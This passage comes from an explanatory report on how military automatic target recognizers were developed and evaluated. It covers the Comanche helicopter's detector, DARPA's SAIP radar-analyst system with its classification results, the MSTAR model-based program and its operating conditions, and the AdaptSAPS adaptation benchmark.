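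- Developers receive a development portion, on which they build and train their software.
- They also receive a self-test portion, on which they can measure their own progress and report it in a standard form.
- The government keeps a sequestered portion and uses it to judge the state of the art and whether a recognizer is ready to move towards use.

The design addresses several of the problems above. All developers are tested on the same images, so differences in score come from the software. They can practise without using the sequestered images, which keeps them from tuning their software to those images. Because the test conditions are listed in writing, disputes over what is representative take place before the test, when nobody yet knows who will benefit, though the list may still not match the conditions of a future war.

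Risko, Thompson and colleagues (2011), in *Redefining automatic target recognition (ATR) performance standards*, object that the standard ROC curve does not show how separable the classes were, so a high curve may come from a good algorithm or from easy images. Running every algorithm on the same problem set shows which performs best on those images, but not how much of each score is due to the images.

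### Comanche's target detector

For years the Army worked on target recognition mainly for the RAH-66 Comanche, a stealthy two-seat scout and attack helicopter that it began developing in 1983. The helicopter's software was to search a sector chosen by the crew, pick out vehicles in the infrared image and classify them. A crew that finds targets sooner spends less time exposed to enemy fire.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress, warned in *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) that the software for detecting and classifying targets "could produce excessive false alarm rates". The warning appears in a table of the program's technical risks. Defense officials rated the program's remaining risks as medium, which generally meant that engineers had demonstrated some capability but not the full capability of an integrated system. The report also gives the probability of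 detecting and classifying targets as an example of a performance goal that a program can commit itself to, though such a goal means little without an accompanying false alarm rate.

Over the next decade, funding problems and redesigns repeatedly delayed the tests. In December 1994 the Secretary of Defense cut Comanche's funding for the following six budget years from $4.2 billion to $2.2 billion. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1995) noted that, under the revised plan, the Army would start production about nine months before operational testing. In 1998 the Army revised the plan again, moving the decision to enter full-scale development 19 months earlier but postponing the flight tests of the electronics that were supposed to inform that decision. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (1999), the infrared sensor had not yet flown on a Comanche prototype. The Army would not fully demonstrate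 the complete set of electronics until December 2006, four months after the main operational test.

The Pentagon's own test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), was just as critical. Its *Comanche (RAH-66)*, in the annual report for fiscal 1999, calls the test strategy "extremely risky". The program had done no dedicated operational testing and had none scheduled until 2004. To enter full-scale development, the helicopter had to pass tests in seven categories, including rate of climb, radar signature and the distance at which the infrared sensor allowed recognition of a target at night. The target detector's false alarm rate was not one of the seven.

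By 2001 the Army's night vision laboratory had proved the infrared sensor in flight, but on a Black Hawk helicopter. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2001) objected that this did not show the sensor would work with Comanche's other systems. It also reported DOT&E's view that, without an operational assessment of the integrated system, nobody could predict with any confidence whether the subsystems would work properly in the field. In October 2002 Lockheed Martin (2002), which made the sensor system, announced that one major part of it, the night vision system that helps the crew fly, had made its first flight on Comanche. The targeting sensors were a separate part.

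That month the Pentagon approved another new schedule. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Acquisition Management of the RAH-66 Comanche* (2003), the first flight of the full electro-optical sensor system moved from December 2002 to April 2004, and the start of operational testing moved from August 2004 to April 2006. The Army also cut its planned purchase from 1,213 helicopters to 650, which raised the average price from $32.7 million to $41.8 million.

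The last public assessment of the target detector came in DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2003. Its chapter *Comanche (RAH-66)* calls the software's performance in laboratory tests "outstanding" in known terrain, but says it can degrade in "complex thermal and spatial clutter". It lists the detection algorithm among the program's remaining technical challenges. The program office had proposed engineering solutions to the known challenges, but nobody would know whether they worked until developmental testing began in fiscal 2005.

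DOT&E gave no figures and did not define "known terrain". It probably meant terrain like that in the images the developers had worked with, and if so, the finding matches what Zelnio and colleagues had argued in 1997. It also matches GAO's 1992 warning. Eleven more years of work had produced a recognizer that did very well in the laboratory under familiar conditions but was still weak against cluttered backgrounds. By then the two prototype helicopters had made 530 flights, mostly to test how the aircraft flew.

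The Army cancelled Comanche in February 2004, two years before operational testing was due to begin. Its leaders wanted to spend the money on unmanned aircraft and on upgrading and replacing existing helicopters, and they argued that the threats to Army aviation had changed since the Cold War. They did not cite the target detector as a reason. Critics had made a similar case for years. The Congressional Research Service (2002) summarized their view that Comanche was designed for a Cold War threat that no longer existed, and that the Army should spend the savings on its Kiowa and Apache helicopters.

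The Army cancelled Comanche before any ordinary crew had used the detector in realistic conditions, so the most important question about it, how well it would serve them, went unanswered. Equipment often does worse in operational tests than in developmental ones. In an annual report from the same period, DOT&E found that reliability was two to four times worse. That figure measures how often equipment fails, and recognition might have suffered more or less. Comanche's crews might have tolerated the false alarms for the sake of speed, or switched the detector off.

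By 2011, Ratches writes, the most important use of recognizers for the Army had shifted from aiming weapons to watching one area for long periods and reporting what had changed. He thought this task might be somewhat easier. The software can compare each new image with earlier ones of the same place, so a rock that looks like a tank need not trigger a new alarm every day.

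## SAIP, a recognizer built to help radar image analysts

The Army wanted Comanche's detector for helicopter crews who might be under fire. In the 1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also funded a recognizer for image analysts, who work in calmer conditions on the ground, searching radar images for vehicles and reporting to commanders. The project was called Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, or SAIP. Lincoln Laboratory, which had built the three-stage radar recognizer of 1993, led the work on the recognition software and the analysts' display.

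### From eight people to three

DARPA expected the radar on Global Hawk, a new unmanned aircraft, to collect enough imagery in a day to cover 140,000 km², roughly the area of North Korea, in pixels about a metre across. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) wrote in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* that a typical wartime team of seven analysts and a supervisor needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and that with SAIP two analysts and a supervisor could do it within five. That would cut the labour per report from about 240 person-minutes to at most 15.

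*An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation* (Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) traces the five-minute limit to studies of how to catch mobile missile launchers such as Scuds. Those studies found that a report had to go out less than five minutes after the radar first imaged the launcher. The designers gave two minutes to the computers and two to the analyst. The radar would fill a screen about once a minute, so two analysts working in parallel would have two minutes for each screen. The designers therefore based the team size on the radar's speed, not on any measurement of how fast people can check a recognizer's output.

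Sisterson and colleagues also put the delay of existing systems at five to fifteen minutes, not thirty. The two figures may cover different amounts of work, but the sixteenfold saving depends on the thirty-minute figure.

### How a cue reached an analyst

SAIP's software found bright spots and scored the chips around them much as the 1993 system did. Separate programs then added evidence that a single chip cannot provide. They assessed the terrain, compared the spot with earlier images of the same place, looked for man-made clutter, and checked whether several spots lay in a pattern typical of a military unit such as a tank battalion. The software combined these scores, dropped the weakest candidates and sent the rest to the classifier in order of priority. Classifying each candidate took about two seconds of processor time, so in very cluttered terrain the classifier could leave some unexamined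 to keep up.

The software cut the radar's continuous strip of imagery into screens, adjusting the edges so that every suspected unit appeared whole on at least one. Each screen took the priority of the most important target or unit on it, and high-priority screens moved ahead in the queue. The analyst pressed "Next" to see an image with its cues. For each cue, the display showed a suggested type, confidence values, a sharpened picture of the object and the stored templates that matched it best. Analysts could correct or delete cues and add vehicles the software had missed, and they decided what went into the report.

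Analysts had to look at all the imagery, at least at low resolution, whether or not it contained cues. They could take as long as they liked over a screen while later ones waited in storage, but a report on a screen that had waited would probably miss the five-minute limit.

Malek, Brett and colleagues (1999), in *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document*, divide an analyst's job into orientation (understanding the question and gathering maps and older images), extracting information from the picture, and reporting. A recognizer's cues mainly speed up the extraction. Even there, the analyst has to know what the commander needs, because the right answer for the same vehicles may be "some enemy tanks" for one purpose and a column threatening a friendly unit for another.

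### Ten vehicles for the templates, eight for the test

Lincoln Laboratory tested the classifier using images of 18 vehicles from MSTAR, a DARPA program that tested recognizers against graded operating conditions. Ten vehicles, each of a different type, supplied the templates, with 72 views of each, and the other eight were used for testing. Six of the eight were further examples of types that had templates: two BMP-2s (Soviet infantry fighting vehicles), two M2 Bradleys and two T-72 tanks. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were confusers, vehicles of types that had no template.

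The classifier compared a chip with a template using *mean squared error*. It took the difference in brightness at each pixel, squared it and averaged the squares, so a perfect match scored zero. The best match among a type's 72 views determined the confidence for that type. If no type matched well enough, the classifier labeled the chip "unknown".

The table gives results at three resolutions and for two sets of images that the laboratory sharpened by computer. The overall score counts a confuser as correctly classified when the classifier reported it as unknown. The third column combines the results for the six vehicles of listed types.

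| Images | Overall score | Listed types named correctly | Humvee reported as unknown | M35 truck reported as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 96% | 187 of 244 | 251 of 255 |
| 0.3 m, sharpened | 96.4% | 97% | 223 of 244 | 248 of 255 |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 92% | 61 of 244 | 242 of 255 |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 47% | 22 of 244 | 175 of 255 |
| 1.0 m, sharpened | 73.4% | 76% | 93 of 244 | 230 of 255 |

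Novak and colleagues concluded that reliable classification of these targets needs a resolution of 0.5 m or better. That seems fair for the listed types, but the Humvee, which was not on the list, accounts for more than three fifths of the correct answers lost between 0.3 m and 0.5 m. At 0.5 m the classifier mistook three quarters of the Humvee images for vehicles on its list, and in 115 of 244 cases it chose the M113, an armoured personnel carrier. The M35 truck caused little trouble at the same resolution. A resolution of 0.5 m could therefore have looked quite safe or hopeless, depending on which unlisted vehicles were used as confusers.

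The T-72 results show how a tank's fittings can affect recognition. The tank that supplied the templates had side skirts, but one of the two test tanks did not. At 0.3 m, the classifier still recognized that tank in 247 of 251 images. The other test tank carried fuel drums on the back, and the classifier reported it as unknown in 39 of 255 images. It never mistook that tank for another vehicle, so an analyst would at least have seen a cue marked "unknown". At 1.0 m the classifier did worse, calling the tank with drums a T-72 in 94 images and identifying it as an American vehicle, such as a Bradley or an M1 tank, in 101.

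More templates might have solved this, but the library was already going to be large. Sisterson and colleagues planned for 30 vehicle types, each with 72 headings, several downward and sideways viewing angles, and nine radar modes. Covering every combination would take about 350,000 templates. The plan had no separate category for a vehicle's fittings, so a T-72 with fuel drums would have had to count as a separate type.

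Each matrix contains about 2,000 images, but they show only eight vehicles, so the percentages look more precise than they are. The 255 pictures of one tank with fuel drums, for example, are evidence about that tank only. Seven of the ten listed types, including the M113, had no test vehicle. All 118 of the classifier's M113 reports at 0.5 m were therefore wrong, and the test could not measure how often the classifier would have recognized a real M113.

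### What sharpening recovered

Global Hawk's wide-area images had a resolution of 1.0 m, at which the plain classifier was wrong more often than right. Analysts could request a second image at 0.3 m, but only of selected places. For the rest, SAIP relied on *high-definition vector imaging*, which extracts finer detail from the radar signal than standard processing does. It sharpened 1.0 m images to about 0.5 m and raised the overall score from 45.4% to 73.4%.

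That gain is nearly three quarters of the difference between real 1.0 m and real 0.5 m images. On sharpened images the classifier rejected somewhat more of the confusers than on real 0.5 m images (323 of 499 against 303), but it named the listed types correctly only 76% of the time, against 92%. Sharpening made little difference on images that were already good.

Sharpening slowed the process because it gave each chip and template nine times as many pixels. The laboratory therefore had the software first use the unsharpened image to roughly estimate the vehicle's heading and pick the five most likely types. The software then compared the sharpened image only with templates of those types near that heading or facing the opposite way, since many vehicles look alike from front and back. This cut the number of comparisons from 450,000 to 7,290 and made the whole process about thirty times faster.

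The price was a few more errors. The correct type was among the five in about 95% of cases, so in about one case in twenty the software discarded the right answer before it looked at the sharpened image. The overall score fell from 73.4% to 70.0%. (The published matrix for the faster version covers 1,560 images, compared with 2,027 for the slower one, so the comparison may not be exact.)

### From the whole scene to a report

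The matrices cover only chips that already contain a vehicle. Novak and colleagues also ran the complete chain at 1.0 m resolution on 1,528 vehicle images and 30 km² of natural and man-made clutter.

| After this stage | Vehicles still detected | False alarms left in 30 km² | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95% | 905 | 30 |
| Discriminator | 90% | 30 | 1 |
| Classifier | 80% | 3 | 0.1 |

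With only three false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.3 per km², assuming they occur independently. "Detected" here means only that the software accepted the vehicle as a target. The faster classifier correctly named about 70% of the listed vehicles when it received them directly, so the full chain probably detected and correctly named a little over 60%.

Global Hawk's radar would cover about 138 km² a minute. At the test's false-alarm rates, the detector alone would mark more than 4,000 false objects in that area, and the full chain would leave about 14. An analyst with two minutes to review that area would have less than nine seconds for each false cue, before looking at any real target. That is tight but perhaps possible. The laboratory left the checks on terrain and earlier images out of this test, and they might have removed some of the 14.

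Unlisted vehicles could make the work much harder. The end-to-end test apparently included neither the Humvee nor the truck, since its 1,528 images match the number for the six vehicles of listed types. In its own test, the faster classifier labeled 110 of 194 Humvee images as a listed type. A road full of unlisted vehicles could therefore produce many more false cues than a rate of 0.1 per km² predicts.

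The other is terrain. Sisterson and colleagues assumed the detector would produce 110 false detections per km² in bad conditions, such as forest around well-populated areas. One set of detections they plotted averaged 170 per km², with some patches far higher. The clutter in the end-to-end test produced 30 per km². The detector's thresholds may have differed, but the test clutter was probably easier than much of the terrain Global Hawk would fly over.

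The training and test vehicles all stood at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where the same radar imaged them in the autumn of 1995. One published image shows all 18 in a single array. For the faster classifier, the downward viewing angle differed by only two degrees between the templates and the test images. The results therefore show that the classifier could recognize another vehicle of the same type on the same ground, but not how it would do in a desert or in snow. Shared backgrounds can also raise scores on MSTAR data, though the fielded software's templates left out the ground around the vehicle, which should have limited that effect. The article doesn't mention camouflage, which Novak and colleagues had made the hard part of their 1993 test.

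### Into the field with real analysts

DARPA developed SAIP as part of an advanced-concept technology demonstration, a type of program in which military users try a prototype before anyone decides whether to buy more. In 1997 the contractor Northrop Grumman moved the system into a military van. The team used it to observe an Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in March and another, Roving Sands, in New Mexico in April. The images came from a radar on the U-2 spy plane, so the system had to work with a different sensor from the one used in the laboratory tests.

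Sisterson and colleagues list seven flights, which produced 1,529 batches of images in nearly 24 hours of collection. That is about one batch a minute, close to the pace the designers had planned for. They report that the system ran reliably and well within its capacity on every mission, and that the analysts "seemed pleased" with it.

This was a good result for a test of software and hardware under load, but it provides little evidence about recognition. Sisterson and colleagues give no detection rate or false alarm rate for the exercises, and they do not report how many analysts took part, how long the reports took or how many were right. Novak and colleagues write that SAIP could already meet the goal of three people and five minutes, but they cite no test of it. The public evidence supports the claim that the computers could keep up with the radar, but it does not show whether two analysts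 could handle the output quickly enough.

A proper test would have given comparable analysts the same images with and without cues, and measured both speed and accuracy. Comparing SAIP's analysts with an older team using older equipment would not be enough, since a better display or easier images could explain the difference. *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition* (2001) also calls for isolating the recognizer's effect from everything else that affects an analyst's work, and describes a demonstration that tried out procedures for doing so. The test would need images with bad cues as well as good ones, because an analyst who trusts a false cue may overlook the real target beside it.

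After the exercises, Northrop Grumman and the other contractors produced enhanced versions of SAIP. There is little public record of the system after that, but DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001) still lists near-real-time, semi-automatic analysis of wide-area imagery among the aims of the agency's sensor research.

Demonstrations of this type often lacked evidence of military usefulness. In 2002 GAO reviewed 24 of the 99 that the Defense Department had started, not including SAIP. The department had set no specific criteria for judging whether a prototype was useful, and the assessments varied widely in scope and quality. For some projects, GAO could find no documentation of military usefulness. It found that 21 of the 24 had delivered at least some useful technology to the forces. One of those 21, a mine-clearing project, delivered only some of its technologies, and users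 in a realistic trial found that its detection equipment raised an unacceptable number of false alarms.

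## MSTAR, a program tested against graded operating conditions

The images used to test SAIP's classifier came from another program, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), which aimed to build a recognizer that would keep working when conditions such as the ground and the viewing angle changed. DARPA funded MSTAR, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory from 1997, managed it. In *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit*, Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999) describe the goal as identifying ground vehicles at any heading and in any state of equipment, from varying radar positions, despite large differences between vehicles of the same type.

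### Predicting an image instead of storing it

A template recognizer can match only what its makers have stored. Adding templates for different fittings, turret positions and half-hidden vehicles would have multiplied the size of SAIP's planned library, which was already huge. MSTAR's designers instead stored a three-dimensional computer model of each vehicle, with movable parts. The software used the model to compute how the vehicle should appear to the radar in a given state, then compared this prediction with the real image. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998) call this method "hypothesize-and-test" in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*.

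Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, list six software modules, which worked roughly as follows:

1. *Focus of attention* finds places in the scene that might contain a target.
2. *Index* suggests what each one could be.
3. *Search* picks a hypothesis to check, for example a T-72 tank heading north-east with its turret turned 30 degrees.
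4. *Predict* calculates which features such a tank should show, such as the positions of its brightest points.
5. *Extract* measures the same features in the real image.
6. *Match* scores the agreement, and *Search* uses the score to refine the hypothesis or try another.

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argue that this design can handle a wide range of targets and conditions without retraining. If a tank's crew has turned the turret, the software tries other turret angles in the model, whereas a template recognizer needs new images of the tank. Engineers must still build a new model for each new type of vehicle, but in principle they can do so without flying a radar past the real vehicle at every heading.

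In return, a model-based recognizer depends on the quality of its predictions. Ross and colleagues divided the influences on an image into three groups. The recognizer has to work out the *class factors*, such as the vehicle's type and heading. It is given the *known factors*, such as the radar's viewing angle. *Noise factors*, such as dents in the hull, are unknown, and the recognizer does not estimate them. A good feature changes a lot with the class factors, hardly at all with the noise factors, and predictably with the known factors. A template recognizer compares one measurement with another, so it can use features that nobody knows how to calculate, but a model-based recognizer cannot, even if those features separate tanks from trucks well.

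In *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016) doubt that radar simulators are accurate enough, particularly for complicated objects such as vehicles at high resolution. A simulator needs an exact model of the vehicle and must calculate how echoes bounce between the vehicle, the ground and nearby objects. Dudgeon reports that MSTAR's engineers allowed for some error by having the software sometimes predict a range of likely brightness values for each pixel, which the matching stage could take into account.

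### The Huntsville and Eglin collections

The Air Force collected images of real vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both times it used STARLOS, a radar from Sandia National Laboratories with a resolution of about a foot. It later released some of the images publicly. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, 2004) gives a full count of the released images. The *depression angle* in the table is the angle of the radar's line of sight below the horizontal.

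| Public release | Huntsville, 1995 | Eglin, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 tanks | 3 | 8 |
| Other vehicles | Three BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles; BTR-60 and BTR-70 troop carriers | T-62 tank, 2S1 howitzer, BRDM-2 scout car, ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, ZIL-131 truck, D7 bulldozer |
| Depression angles for vehicles | 15° and 17° | 15° and 17° for all; 30° and 45° for four |
| Typical number of images per vehicle at 15° and 17° | 195 and 232 | 274 and 299 |
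| Background scenes without targets | 100 | None |

The release contains 17,096 target images. Of these, 2,539 show Slicy, a metal test object made of simple shapes that reflect radar in known ways. The other 14,557 show just 22 vehicles, half of them T-72s. The American vehicles that confused SAIP's classifier, such as the Humvee, are not in the public set.

The Air Force identified each vehicle by its serial number, so a tester can train a recognizer on one T-72 and test it on another. The eight Eglin T-72s cover five versions of the tank. Four carried fuel drums, and one of those also had reactive armour (explosive blocks fixed to the outside).

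Coverage of other conditions is much thinner. Nearly four fifths of the vehicle images were taken at 15° or 17°. Only three vehicles appear with parts such as the turret, gun or hatches moved. All 743 of those images were taken at 30° or 45°, in different scenes from the ordinary images of the same vehicles. Testing a recognizer trained at 17° on images with a turned turret therefore changes the turret position, viewing angle and scene at once. Comparing the result with the recognizer's score on ordinary images at the same angle would remove the effect of the angle, but not of the scene.

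By 2004 the Air Force had listed 150 papers that used the public MSTAR data. *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) argues that the dataset's centered targets and scarce clutter make recognition artificially easy.

### How each condition changes the image

According to El-Darymli and colleagues, researchers call operating conditions *standard* when they are the same as those in training or very close to them, and *extended* otherwise. Whether a condition is extended therefore depends on the training data. A depression angle of 30° is extended for a recognizer trained at 17°, but not for one trained at 30°.

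The *depression angle* affects both the vehicle's shadow and the apparent position of its upper parts. The radar beam cannot reach the ground behind a vehicle, so that ground appears as a dark shadow. At depression angle *δ*, a point at height *h* on the vehicle casts its shadow *h* / tan *δ* behind it. Radar also positions echoes in the image by how long they take to return. The top of a vehicle is closer to the radar than the ground directly beneath it, so the top appears shifted towards the radar by *h* × tan *δ*. The table gives both distances for the roof of a tank 2.2 metres high.

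| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Shift of the roof towards the radar |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 17° | 7.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 3.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 45° | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |

The roof shifts in the image by less than 10 centimetres between 17° and 15°, well below the radar's resolution. Between 17° and 45°, it shifts by about 1.5 metres and the shadow shrinks by five metres. Training a recognizer at 17° and testing it at 15° therefore barely tests whether it can handle a new angle.

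The *squint angle* measures how far forward or backward the radar points from straight out to the side of the aircraft. When the radar points straight to the side, the vehicle's upper parts shift exactly opposite to the shadow. With squint, the shift and the shadow are no longer in line, so the whole outline is skewed.

*Articulation* means parts of the vehicle have moved. Turning a turret moves the gun barrel and changes the corners between turret and hull, which can produce some of the strongest echoes. Dudgeon notes that crews tend to leave the gun facing straight ahead or straight behind, or about 10 degrees to one side so that the driver can use the hatch. In most tactical formations it stays within 45 degrees of straight ahead. A test with turrets at every angle would therefore give too much weight to positions that are rare in the field.

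*Configuration* covers what the crew has attached to or loaded onto the vehicle. Fuel drums add bright reflections and can hide part of the hull. A truck may be empty or full, with or without a canvas roof. *Version* differences are built in at the factory and may be harder to spot, because two tanks both called T-72 can have different armour and fittings.

*Concealment* can remove parts of the target's image or add false ones. A wall or a line of trees may block the radar's view of part of the vehicle. A tall object behind the vehicle can add false parts, because its top appears shifted towards the radar and may overlap the vehicle in the image. Camouflage nets scatter the radar waves. MSTAR's developers reported that their software could use a vehicle's shadow to form hypotheses about targets that were up to 30% hidden.

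### Independent tests and seven measures

*MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes three years of regular evaluations by testers independent of the developers. Under an early plan for testing the feature software, the contractors were to do most of the routine analysis. Government evaluators would make spot checks, fill gaps, resolve conflicting results and run any tests that especially needed independence. The Air Force's evaluation center sorted existing images into groups for different kinds of test and sequestered some of them. The evaluators also had to choose the test conditions carefully, because keeping images secret does not by itself make a test hard.

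A single average over all those conditions would hide why a recognizer makes errors. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) proposed seven measures, four of performance and three of cost. *A Compact Methodology to Understand, Evaluate, and Predict the Performance* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) explains that the performance measures depend on how four sets of conditions overlap: those in the training data, those the model covers, those in the test, and those of actual use. The examples below assume a recognizer trained on T-72s with the turret facing forward. Its model allows the turret to turn but does not include reactive armour.

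| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Performance in conditions found in the training data | Another T-72 with its turret forward |
| Extensibility | Performance in conditions that the model covers but the training data do not | A T-72 with its turret turned |
| Robustness | Performance in conditions outside both the model and the training data | A T-72 with reactive armour |
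| Utility | Performance in the conditions of actual use | Finding T-72s during a war |
| Efficiency | How much computing the recognizer needs | Processor time per chip |
| Scalability | How costs grow with more targets and conditions | Storage for 30 vehicle types instead of 10 |
| Synthetic trainability | How far computed images can replace real ones in training | Adding a vehicle that nobody can borrow |

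Tests of extensibility check whether the model-based design delivers its main promised benefit. A pure template recognizer has no model beyond its stored images, so anything new to it counts as a test of robustness. A model-based recognizer might be no more accurate than a template recognizer and still be the better choice because it can handle turned turrets.

Whether a failure counts against extensibility or robustness depends on what the developers say their model covers. If they claim less, some failures count against robustness instead of extensibility, so evaluators need that claim in writing before the test. Utility is harder still to measure because nobody can sample the conditions of a future war. Testers can only estimate it from conditions they think will be similar.

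In November 1997 MSTAR's evaluators ran experiments to measure how sensitive recognition was to the extended conditions. They warned that even these tests did not reproduce battlefield conditions. Li and colleagues, summarizing published experiments of this kind, write that the recognition rate was "very sensitive" to the extended conditions tested, but give no figures. SAIP's trouble with a T-72 that carried fuel drums shows that a single change can matter, but that case involved one tank and a different recognizer, so it cannot substitute for the MSTAR results.

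### Conditions in combination

A tank in the field may have its turret turned, carry fuel drums and stand under a net at once. According to Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, testers seldom tried such combinations. Timothy Ross, who worked on MSTAR's evaluations, sponsored the thesis. In the common practice Higdon describes, testers began with a baseline, such as a T-72 on grass with its turret forward, changed one condition, collected images, and restored the baseline before changing the next.

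Suppose a recognizer identifies 95% of tanks in the baseline condition, 80% with the turret turned and 75% under a net. Adding the two losses predicts 60% for a tank with both changes. The real figure could be 30% if the recognizer relies on the hull when the turret is turned and the net hides the hull. It could also be 75% if both changes cause errors on the same images. Testing one change at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

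Higdon recommends *factorial* tests, which use every combination of the chosen conditions. Three conditions with two settings each require eight tests, compared with four when testers change one condition at a time. Ten such conditions would require 1,024. To save money, testers can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. For three conditions, a half-size design has four tests, and each condition is present in two of them. However, this design cannot separate the effect of one condition from the joint effect of the other two, so testers who suspect that conditions interact need a larger one.

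Higdon compared the methods on simulated scores rather than a real recognizer's, so the thesis does not show how strongly conditions interact in radar images. Its case for testing combinations does not depend on knowing this, because testers can only find out whether conditions interact by testing some of them together. *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory* (2000) contrasts target recognition with commercial tasks such as reading printed text, where engineers know the boundaries of the problem well enough to test a system rigorously.

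### AdaptSAPS and learning between missions

If a test cannot cover every condition, a recognizer might learn about the others while in use. At a conference in April 2003, Steve Welby of DARPA argued that static test problems had become less relevant to what the military faced. Ed Zelnio of the Air Force Research Laboratory suggested turning the existing images into a changing problem, and in August 2003 the laboratory released AdaptSAPS, a free software package that does this with the public MSTAR data.

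The recognizer starts with very little training. It receives 72 images of one T-72 at a depression angle of 17°, and 72 chips of the easiest clutter, such as grass and forest canopy. It then goes through ten missions of 120 chips each. For every chip, the package follows the same steps:

1. It gives the recognizer the chip without the answer.
2. The recognizer decides whether the chip contains a target and states the probability that it does.
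3. The package reveals the answer, and the recognizer may adjust itself before the next chip.

The first mission resembles the training data. Later missions add other T-72s, other types of vehicle, harder clutter and confusers. Two of them mainly change the share of chips that show targets, from 40% to 60% and then to 30%. In the tenth mission, 30% of the chips show confusers (a truck, a bulldozer or Slicy) and another 30% show isolated man-made objects such as small buildings. The recognizer is notified when a new mission begins, but not of what has changed.

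Wise and colleagues combined two qualities into one score:

MOPA = (*E* + (1 − *D*)) / 2

MOPA stands for "measure of performance of adaptation", and lower is better. *E* measures the error in the recognizer's stated probabilities. Of the chips given a probability of 80%, about 80% should contain targets. The package sorts the chips by stated probability and divides them into five equal groups. It compares each group's average stated probability with the actual share of targets, then takes the root mean square of the five differences (the square root of their average square). *D* is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen target receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

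The following example uses invented results for one mission with 48 targets among its 120 chips.

| Group of 24 chips | Average stated probability | Targets in group | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.20 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Third | 0.50 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 22 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

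The root mean square of the differences gives *E* ≈ 0.13. There are 48 × 72 = 3,456 ways to pair a target with a non-target. A pair scores one point if the target is in the higher group and half a point if both are in the same group, for a total of 3,000 points. *D* is about 3,000 / 3,456 ≈ 0.87, and MOPA = (0.13 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.13.

The formula can produce odd rankings. Suppose a second recognizer assigns a probability of 0.6 to every target and 0.4 to everything else. It separates the two perfectly, so *D* = 1, but every probability is off by 0.4. Its MOPA is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.20, which is worse than the first recognizer's score. The package ignores the yes-or-no decisions when calculating the score. A user who needs trustworthy probabilities might accept this ranking, but a user who only needs the targets found would not. Reporting *E* and *D* separately is more informative.

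Small samples also inflate *E*. The package reports MOPA for each quarter of a mission to show whether the recognizer is improving. A quarter has only 30 chips, so each of the five groups has six. If half of all such chips are really targets, the share of targets in a group of six will typically differ from one half by about 0.20 by chance, compared with 0.10 in a group of 24. Wise and colleagues therefore advise comparing only scores from samples of similar size.

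AdaptSAPS also assumes perfect feedback after every chip. In real operations the answers would come from analysts, who might need days to confirm a target and who make mistakes that a recognizer could learn. Wise and colleagues planned to add errors to the feedback in a later version. Adaptation also complicates assurance, because a recognizer that has adjusted itself is no longer the one evaluators tested. Retraining later became a practical matter for the Navy's sea-mine recognizers.

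Researchers could use the package to study adaptation, but its release was not evidence that adaptation works. Many of the early users who answered a questionnaire were still experimenting and had no real conclusions.

### Predicting performance in untested conditions

Dudgeon wanted to know the limits of recognition in a given situation before anyone built the sensor or collected the images. Large test runs do not establish those limits. Suppose two recognizers, trained on images taken at a 17° depression angle, both score 95% on thousands of images at 15°. One relies on shadow length and the other on bright points low on the hull. At 30° the shadow is about half as long, so the first recognizer may fail while the second does not. Testing on another million images at 15° would not reveal this difference. To predict it, engineers need to know which features each recognizer relies on and how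 the new angle changes them.

Many of the methods that Dudgeon reviews start from Bayes' rule. If *s* is the radar image and *x* a possible target type, the probability of that type given the image is

*p*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*s* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / *p*(*s*).

Here *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability that a target of type *x* would produce this image, *p*(*x*) is how common the type is, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of the image. If engineers knew all of these, they could calculate the error rate of the best possible recognizer. If that rate were too high, no new algorithm would help, and the military would need a better sensor or additional information. Other researchers use information theory to calculate how much information about the target's type remains in the sensor's image.

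Researchers can use such a model to answer questions that they could not answer by testing one recognizer. William Irving, Robert Washburn and Eric Grimson modeled recognizers that use only the positions of the brightest points in a radar image. They concluded that none of these could detect 90% of targets with only 0.001 false alarms per km². Dudgeon considers their model of clutter too optimistic, but this strengthens their conclusion, since real clutter would make the goal even harder to reach. If a model predicted success, the same optimism could make the prediction wrong.

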